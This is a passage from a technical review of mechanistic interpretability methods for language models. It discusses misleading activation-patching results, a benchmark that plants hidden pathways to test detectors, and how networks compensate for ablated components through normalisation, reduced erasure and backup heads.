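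Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One, which they call disconnected, differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The other, which they call dormant, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. The misleading direction combines them:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Their toy network copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. On real inputs, only the third unit affects the output. Suppose an experimenter patches along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. The third unit still holds 1, so the patch succeeds only by activating the second unit, which is zero on every real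 input.

Makelov and colleagues also found such a direction while studying indirect object identification. It seemed to encode the position of the names in the sentence, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributes little to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. They report similar results for factual recall. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange information, and find it implausible that all of them are part of the model's real computation. But they don't reject the method altogether. They also found a direction that faithfully encodes name positions, confirmed its role with further experiments, and argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

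Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say the cases are discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the null-space part of v (the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero) and checks whether the remainder still works. In the toy network, this test rejects the right direction, which is the third unit alone, (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

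This counterexample depends on how the experimenter scales the remainder. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the failure worse. In this network, rescaling removes the failure, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's main criticism of it.

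The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP experiment on name positions, patching produced the predicted answer in only 0 to 4.2% of cases, while the model solves 91.6% of the original tasks. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how far the patch shifted the logit difference. A researcher who required the patch to change the model's answer would have rejected these directions anyway.

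Wu and colleagues say, less convincingly, that swaps between real inputs stay among natural states by construction. The patched state (3, 2, 1) does not have the natural form (x, 0, x), and Grant and colleagues prove that for most shapes of the natural region, some swaps must leave it.

### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Nobody knows in advance which successful patches in a real network used its normal mechanism, so researchers had no way to check a detector for those that didn't. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (preprint, September 2026), Liu and Chen address this by planting hidden pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations.

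The main tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted pathway had 24 units, which fired only if a later layer's input extended further in a certain direction than it did on any benchmark prompt. The pathways therefore left the models' answers to those prompts unchanged. When an intervention produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the pathway off and checked whether the answer flipped. If it did, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

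They planted four kinds of pathway. The "silent" kind consists of new units that write directly to the output. The "hijack" kind drives one existing neuron, and the "distributed" kind spreads the drive over 64 neurons. In these three kinds, individual units leave their natural range. The "in-range" kind spreads the drive over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

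One obvious check is to measure the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen instead use later layers to compute a measure called hidden-pathway contribution. They rerun the intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, as a fraction of the typical preference on natural prompts. A stronger version first moves each layer's activation towards the patterns of neighbouring natural activations, so it can also respond to unusual combinations of values.

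The table gives each detector's AUROC among successful interventions. This is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success higher than a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score genuine successes higher. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Distance, in-range | Clamping, in-range | Stronger version, in-range |
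|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronoun | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verb | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronoun | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronoun | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
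| Qwen2.5-7B, pronoun | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small change in activations, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance from natural activations was a better indicator, scoring 0.65 to 0.84 for visible pathways, when they included failed interventions and tested whether a pathway supplied more than half of the decision. Distance can therefore help detect pathway activity in general, but it often fails among the successful interventions that researchers would use as evidence.

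Two other, more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. The second measure, which Grant and colleagues proposed, involves isolating the unnatural part of an altered activation, adding it to natural activations and checking whether the output changes. It scored between 0.23 and 0.87 in Liu and Chen's reimplementation.

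Clamping scores high on visible pathways partly because of how the benchmark determines the right answer. Liu and Chen determined it by switching the unit off, which is almost the same operation as forcing a silent unit back to its natural value of zero. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping did poorly on most of them. The stronger version helped on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but no detector was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

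The exact scores are also uncertain. The table averages scores over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 pronoun results instead, clamping's scores on visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed several scores by up to 0.21.

The benchmark also tested DAS, an algorithm that searches for a direction that produces the right answer. With visible pathways present, DAS relied mainly on them for 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in one Qwen setting. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions in which activations vary most. It still succeeded on 8 to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence for a natural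 mechanism if the search could have found an easier hidden route.

### Results in unmodified models

Planting pathways in a model tests what a detector can find, but not how often hidden pathways arise on their own. To estimate how often they do, Liu and Chen applied clamping to unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that lost more than one typical natural preference. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, these made up an average of at most 0.8% of successful interventions for each model and task.

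Restricted DAS is a more demanding test because it must avoid the direction most likely to carry the genuine information. When Liu and Chen excluded that direction and just one main direction of variation, they found 2,232 successes across three tasks in Pythia-6.9B, none of which exceeded the threshold. The success rate fell sharply when they excluded more directions, so they think the genuine information extends beyond the few directions they removed.

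Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 restricted successes exceeded the threshold with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20, where full patches and mean-difference patches produced no such cases. In each case, neurons that are active on natural inputs went outside their usual range.

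Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates because they cannot independently tell which mechanism produced the answer. Clamping may also overstate the dependence if it triggers compensation in later layers. On indirect object identification, none of Qwen's restricted successes exceeded the threshold.

The low rates elsewhere are only limited evidence that wrong-mechanism successes are rare. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of these successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% through in-range ones. Clamping covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models Liu and Chen checked only every second later MLP layer. They also intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer misleading successes. Liu and Chen's results therefore cannot show how common such successes are for directions inside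 MLP layers.

### Methods for staying near natural states

One remedy is to make DAS prefer more natural activations while it learns. For each swap, Grant and colleagues collect natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce, and average them to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the altered activation, their counterfactual latent loss is

½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

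The loss falls as the altered activation gets closer to the target in distance and direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small amount of this loss to the DAS objective reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied a version of the loss only to the directions that carried the variables. Used alone, it reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was also associated with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set. But they warn that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The loss also uses an average as its target, and in their toy network the average of two A activations is not classified as A.

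Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model, the kind of system used to generate images, on a language model's activations. It learns their distribution without assuming that natural activations fill a simple shape, and can move an altered activation back towards that distribution, much as image models can make an unrealistic picture more realistic. This may preserve structure that averages and straight lines miss. But it checks the activation only where the experimenter changed it, and Liu and Chen's results show that activations that look natural there can still trigger a hidden pathway later in the network.

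Liu and Chen instead penalised DAS for producing unusual activations in later MLP layers. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with visible pathways, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often but still relied on planted pathways for 92–100% of its remaining successes. The penalty can steer a search towards the normal mechanism, but it cannot make the search trustworthy if the researcher has excluded that mechanism.

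A simpler approach is to leave the intervention alone and flag suspicious results. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to each component's natural activations, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

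The library flags the patch if D exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference between two answers' scores, and pernicious otherwise. Nadaf does not report testing these labels.

Both thresholds are questionable. The squared distance of a draw from the mean of a normal distribution equals, on average, the number of dimensions. The reward models in the paper have 4,096-dimensional activations, so an ordinary activation would lie about 64 from the mean, and a cut-off of 2 would flag almost everything. The 10% rule is flawed because a patch that works through the normal mechanism should also have a large effect. The rule would label such a patch pernicious whenever its activation was unusual, even if the unusual part had no effect.

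### What carries over to ablation

Most of this evidence concerns patches meant to produce a particular answer, where the risk is that a success is misleading. Zero, mean and resample ablation have no target answer, so a hidden pathway can mislead by either adding to the damage or hiding it.

The geometry applies most directly to resample ablation, which replaces a component's output with its value on another input. If we treat the outputs of all components as one long vector, this replacement swaps coordinates, which is how P and Q came to disagree. Mean ablation may insert a value the component never produces, and Nadaf describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. The null-space argument applies to every kind of replacement, because if the unusual part has no effect on later computation, it cannot explain a change in the output.

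The rates do not carry over to ablating with zeros or patching from an unrelated prompt. Liu and Chen's figure of at most 0.8% comes mainly from paired prompts that differ in one variable, which may disturb the model less. The interaction effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe also tend to grow with distance, but distance alone is not enough evidence that a hidden pathway is responsible for the result.

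Researchers would need to modify clamping before using it to study self-repair. Liu and Chen clamp only MLP neurons, but the backups that Wang and colleagues found are attention heads. Clamping could also block genuine compensation that pushes a neuron slightly beyond its usual range, or cause new compensation in unclamped components. To find out whether backup heads preserve an answer, researchers have to measure what those heads contribute before and after the ablation.

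## Measuring how much the rest of the network compensates

To measure compensation, an experimenter runs the network twice on the same prompt. In the clean run, they record the logit of one chosen token and every component's direct effect on it. In the second run, they ablate one component, let all later ones respond, and record the same numbers again. If nothing else in the network changed, the logit would change by exactly as much as the ablated component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

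self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the token's logit in the ablated run minus its logit in the clean run, and ΔDE is the same difference for the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its replacement adds nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss.

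The replacement can affect this result. If the replacement adds 0.1 to the correct token's logit, ΔDE is −0.4, and the same drop in the logit gives a self-repair of only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda found that resampled values usually add almost nothing, so they often treat ΔDE as the clean direct effect with its sign reversed. The table uses the same approximation.

| Clean direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
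|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that lowers the logit |

In the overcorrection case, the correct token's logit ends up higher than before the ablation. In the breakage case, the logit falls by more than the head itself contributed, because later components relied on it. The last row shows why a negative value does not always mean breakage. If a head lowers the logit by 0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, later components have offset part of the change, as in the second row.

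Self-repair is a net figure. In the second toy network from the opening section, it is −2 − (−3) = 1, which combines C's gain of 2 with B's loss of 1. To separate these changes, the experimenter compares each later component's direct effect in the two runs. McGrath and colleagues call the sum of these changes over all later layers the compensatory effect. They hold the divisor σ at its clean value, so their sum excludes compensation from normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda's formula includes.

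### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues applied this procedure to every attention and MLP layer of their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token. For each ablation, they inserted the layer's output from 15 other prompts in turn and averaged the results, because the effect varied substantially depending on which prompt the output came from.

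In one example, they ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then added much more to the top token's logit than in the clean run, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it by less.

Over the whole dataset, a layer's direct effect poorly predicted the damage from ablating it, except in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line for each attention layer, relating its direct effect on each prompt to the compensation that followed ablating it. The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

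This percentage measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance. The amount restored depends on the slope, which was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where it was strongest. Ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would then lower the logit by only 0.6, the same as ablating a layer that adds 0.6 and gets no compensation.

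The network compensated little for ablation of the last few layers, as one would expect with so few layers after them. Ablating the early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, so the line is of little use for judging compensation there.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These results might have been specific to factual prompts, or to interventions as large as removing a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda tested both possibilities by ablating one attention head at a time on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and replaced each head's output with its value on unrelated text. They tracked the logit of the actual next token, whether or not the model had favoured it.

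For many heads, the average drop in the logit was smaller than the head's average direct effect. This was true even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation can compensate because no attention or MLP layer follows. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens for each model.

A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens would mostly measure noise. For their comparison across models, Rushing and Nanda kept the 2% of tokens on which each head most raised the right answer's logit. On these tokens, the network partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but removing a head usually still caused a small, noticeable drop. Because the averages cover only the tokens where each head helps most, they don't show what happens when the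 same heads lower the right token's logit.

The results for individual tokens varied far more than the averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. On average, the network seemed to compensate for two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6. But on some tokens the repair was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it was larger, so the model did better without the head. A third head, 20.14, had large direct effects with no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda think the network may compensate for this head almost completely.

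Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data. The close fit at layer 23 in Chinchilla is consistent with this, since it came from whole layers, a single kind of prompt and an average over 15 donors. Rushing and Nanda describe replacing a head's output with its value from one other text, so some of the variation between their tokens may come from the donor rather than the later components.

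When repair is expressed as a percentage of the direct effect, tokens with very small direct effects can distort the average. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and the logit rises by 0.19 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.2, or 2,000% of the direct effect. One such token among a hundred raises the average by 20 percentage points. When Rushing and Nanda estimated the share due to normalisation, they therefore used only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Even then, an average of 30% could mean that the network recovers 30% of the loss on every token, or that it recovers all of the loss on three tokens in ten and none on the rest. An experimenter who wants to know whether an ablation can be trusted on a particular prompt therefore needs the distribution as well as the average.

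### Compensation that direct effects miss

The formula works best for components that directly affect the answer's logit. For a head with no direct effect, such as one that detects the repeated name in the indirect object task, self-repair equals the change in the logit. If another head fully compensates, the logit does not change and self-repair is zero, as it would be for a useless head. If no other head compensates and the logit falls by 1, self-repair is −1. The formula counts this drop as breakage, although it is only the loss of the head's normal contribution through later components. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their study covers only the repair of direct effects, and the same limit explains why Chinchilla's early layers are hard to assess.

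Removing several such components at once can reveal redundancy among them. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those in training. Each had four layers of four heads, plus four MLP layers. Ye looked for components that did little harm when removed but had high gradients, meaning that small changes to their weights would strongly affect the model's error. Ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 43.8 points when they were ablated together.

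The joint loss is 14 times the average loss from removing one component. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but the figure doesn't compare the joint loss with the sum of the individual losses. Ye placed 35 attention heads in this group across the ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of them, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum.

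The models also differed widely. In two of them, accuracy fell from above 70% to zero when Ye removed the whole group, although removing one member at a time changed it by less than 3 points on average. In another, removing one member lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the whole group lowered it by only 14.

As with GPT-2 small's MLP layers, small losses may have added up without the remaining components behaving any differently. Ye counted an answer as right only if the whole list was correct, which could have hidden those losses until several components were removed together.

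### Replacing direct effects with total effects

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that direct effects become less reliable the further a component is from the output. They think this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They propose measuring a later component's total effect instead, once in the normal network and again after disturbing an earlier component.

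Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then changed the values of these neurons in steps, from those on one statement towards those on its partner.

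Ahmad and colleagues used a scale on which 1 is the clean value, −1 is the partner's value and 0 is halfway. At each step, they patched a later unit, such as a single neuron, with its value from the partner statement and measured how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They disturbed the core neurons in the runs both with and without this patch, so the difference isolates what the later unit contributes in the disturbed network, including its effects through later components.

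Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the disturbance. In 52 of these, the contribution rose as the core neurons' signal weakened, as expected if they were compensating. Lines fitted to the results at 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half steps fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. A standard ablation tests only one replacement value on each prompt, so it cannot show whether a unit responds gradually or is a backup that activates only when the signal is nearly gone.

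The steps also show why the measured compensation depends on the replacement. Suppose a core neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with the average, 4, moves the neuron from 1 to 0 on the scale. Replacing it with zero moves the neuron to −2, beyond its value on the false statement. If a later unit's contribution rises by 0.5 for each step of 1, the average gives a compensation of 0.5 and zero gives 1.5, although the connection between the two units is the same in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levels off beyond −1, so the real gap would probably be smaller.

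Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output raises or lowers the logits of words related to truth and falsity, and they tested only one task in these four models. The proportion that compensates may therefore differ for other units, tasks or models. An experimenter also can't add up the units' total effects to find the overall compensation, because one unit's effect may pass through another and be counted twice. Direct effects avoid this double counting, which is a good reason to keep using them for components near the output.

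### Opposition between adjacent layers

Another approach compares the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, rather than the logits. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this in ordinary runs, without ablation. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Over about 100,000 tokens, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average similarity of around −0.2 in five of seven model families, so each layer partly cancelled the one before it. This effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern, and layers further apart did not cancel each other on average in any family.

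Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer's output causes the next layer to oppose it by scaling that output from zero to double its normal size before the next layer received it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing one, especially in the earlier layers. This looks like self-repair in a part of the network where measuring direct effects reveals little. But they warn that such extreme changes put the model in states it does not normally reach, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the usual opposition.

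Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, reran the released procedure on the main model and got a smaller average similarity, −0.123, for the layers in question. They also divided what the next layer adds along the previous layer's output into separate parts, as fractions of that output's size:

next layer's contribution = A + C − D

A comes from the next layer's attention. C is what that layer's MLP would add without the previous layer's output in its input, and D is how much less the MLP adds when that output is present. If that output were removed from its input, the MLP would therefore restore D. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, D averaged 0.336 over the middle layers, so the next MLP alone would make up for about a third of the loss along that direction.

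Suppose A + C is 0.2 and D is 0.3. The next layer contributes −0.1 in the clean run, which looks like opposition. Without the previous layer's output, and with attention held fixed, it contributes 0.2. If A + C is 0.4 instead, its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The MLP compensates by 0.3 in both cases, but opposition appears in the clean run only in the first. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that GPT-2 resembles the second case, so the lack of opposition that Patrawala and colleagues saw there does not mean that its layers fail to compensate. The example also suggests a simpler explanation for the reversal after removal. The next layer may have been adding something in that direction all along, with D outweighing it in the clean run.

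Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit, though they did not test this. To check whether the next MLP specifically opposes what the previous layer has just written, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured how strongly it opposes small changes in different directions. In every model with gated MLPs, which most current language models use, the MLP opposed the previous layer's output for the current token 88 to 99% as strongly as it opposed that layer's output for another token.

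On average, the MLP's output therefore opposes most of what it reads, and some of the compensation after an ablation may be this general response. Before attributing the compensation to the loss of a component's information, an experimenter would need to subtract a different vector of the same size from the stream, such as the component's output for an unrelated token, and check whether later layers restore less of it.

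## What produces the compensation

Some of the compensation comes from σ, the divisor in the final normalisation, and needs no response from any later layer. This divisor grows with the length of the residual stream. Below, S is the value of σ in the clean run and S′ is its value in the ablated run. Rushing and Nanda derived how the division alone changes a logit when the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond.

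Let r be the clean stream, w the token's stored vector and d the change that the ablation makes to the stream. The clean logit is r·w / S, and the ablated logit is (r + d)·w / S′. At the clean divisor, the head's direct effect changes by ΔDE = d·w / S, so the ablated logit equals (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the clean logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the clean logit is 10, the head's lost contribution is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.19.

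Subtracting ΔDE from both sides shows where the repair comes from:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the logit that remains without the head, so the repair comes from scaling up every other component's contribution. The size of the repair depends little on how much the head contributed. If the head had added only 0.1, the repair would still be about 0.2, and removing the head would raise the logit by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation can compensate.

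Removing a head shrinks the divisor when the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), with length 10. If the head supplied (0.6, 0.8) of it, removing the head shortens the stream to 9. If the head supplied (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the stream, removing it leaves (5.2, 8.6), which is slightly longer than 10. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it too, so their outputs point in similar directions.

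They checked this on one head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head most helped the right answer, S/S′ exceeded one in 90.66% of cases with resampled values, 98.75% with means and 100% with zeros. These figures measure how often normalisation amplified the remaining logits, but not by how much. Zeros don't always change the divisor the most. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three replacements changed it by similar amounts.

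Because researchers centre the logits so that they average zero, a smaller normalisation divisor multiplies all of them by the same factor, which widens the gaps between tokens without changing their order. If that factor is 1.02, a gap of 10 grows by 0.2, and GPT-2 small's average gap of 3.56 between the two names in the indirect object task would grow by only 0.07. Unless the factor was much larger, normalisation can't explain why the model performed so well without its name movers.

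Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers of several models. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. Because the figure depends on how they selected tokens and capped the percentages, they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than a precise measurement. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of the *self-repair*, which is a different quantity. If the network restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation supplies 30 of those 60 points, normalisation accounts for half the self-repair.

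### Erasure that stops

A later component can also restore part of a lost logit by no longer reducing it. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one, responding to that output, subtracts 0.7. The early component has a direct effect of 1, but the two together add only 0.3. Removing the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3. The self-repair formula gives 0.7, although no component has taken over the early one's function.

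The table compares this with a later component that does take over. The early component adds 1 in every clean run and nothing after the ablation.

| Later component | Its clean contribution | Its contribution after ablation | Combined, clean | Combined, after ablation | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Erases | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Takes over | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

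The ablation lowers the logit by 0.3 in both of the last two cases, but this means something different in each. Under erasure, 0.3 is a fair measure of what the early component contributes to the final answer, and its direct effect exaggerates its role. Under takeover, the early component added 1 to the logit in the clean run, so the ablation understates its contribution. An experimenter can tell the cases apart only by looking at what the later component contributed before the ablation.

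McGrath and colleagues, who named the hydra effect, found that Chinchilla compensated for ablations both through other attention layers contributing more and through MLP layers erasing less. The balance changed with depth. Attention layers accounted for much more of the response to early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLP layers' response was more predictable. At layer 23, where the direct effect best predicted the compensation, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, with almost no growth in other attention layers.

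Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens on which that layer compensated most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole often strongly raised that logit, so the erasure was not visible in the layer's total contribution.

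A few neurons often produced much of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet on over 40% of the tokens tested, the strongest compensating neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda connect this to "suppression neurons", which lower the probabilities of related groups of tokens. If each neuron suppresses its own group, different prompts will trigger compensation from different neurons.

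Selecting the neurons whose contributions rose most probably makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. The largest of 11,008 changes will be large even if most neurons only fluctuate, and this selection favours neurons whose contributions started unusually low. About 40% of neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. Repeating the analysis after removing a head that adds nothing to the correct token would show how much of the apparent erasure comes from the selection.

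Attention heads can erase too. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. In the indirect object task, the name movers make "Mary" the likely answer, and 10.7 lowers its likelihood. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less.

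This explains why the head did less harm after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, but not why it then helped. When a component stops erasing, its contribution to the logit difference can rise to zero at most. The damaged model may have favoured "John" at that point in the network. The head would then have suppressed the wrong name, which raises the logit difference just as promoting the right one would.

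### Later heads that take over

Some changes are too large for either mechanism to explain. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the combined contribution of eight heads nearly tripled, far more than normalisation could plausibly add. Reduced erasure could explain little of the increase, because heads that already contribute positively overall do little erasing. At least some of them must have produced more of the right answer than before.

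Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each refine a draft of the final prediction in the residual stream, instead of each doing one fixed step in a long chain. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do the task. The first one to read the signal does it and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete, so the others don't act. If an experimenter removes the first head, the task remains undone and a later head does it, without any part of the network needing to detect damage.

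The backup name movers fit this account fairly well. They also copy names on ordinary text, so they don't need an ablation to activate this ability. In another experiment, researchers fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began copying names. The backups can therefore do the task from the same information, and something between the two sets of heads normally stops them. But replacing their input this way amounts to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between, so the experiment doesn't show that a "task complete" signal from the name movers is what stops them.

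To look for such a signal more directly, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads, then ran the head again. In GPT-2 Medium, head 21.1 contributed less to the right answer when they did this, and less still when they first multiplied the output by three or five. One would expect this if the head's output includes a signal that its work is done. But other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects. It would also help to know whether 21.1 responds the same way to another head's output, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLP layers oppose most of what they read.

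Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda report, anecdotally, that the network doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit also work as one step in a sequence, which is hard to reconcile with many interchangeable layers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are so basic that they have dedicated heads, while others are too complex to repeat in several places. This may be true, but unless those tasks can be identified beforehand, the hypothesis is compatible with both the presence and the absence of compensation.

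### Treating an ablation as a dose

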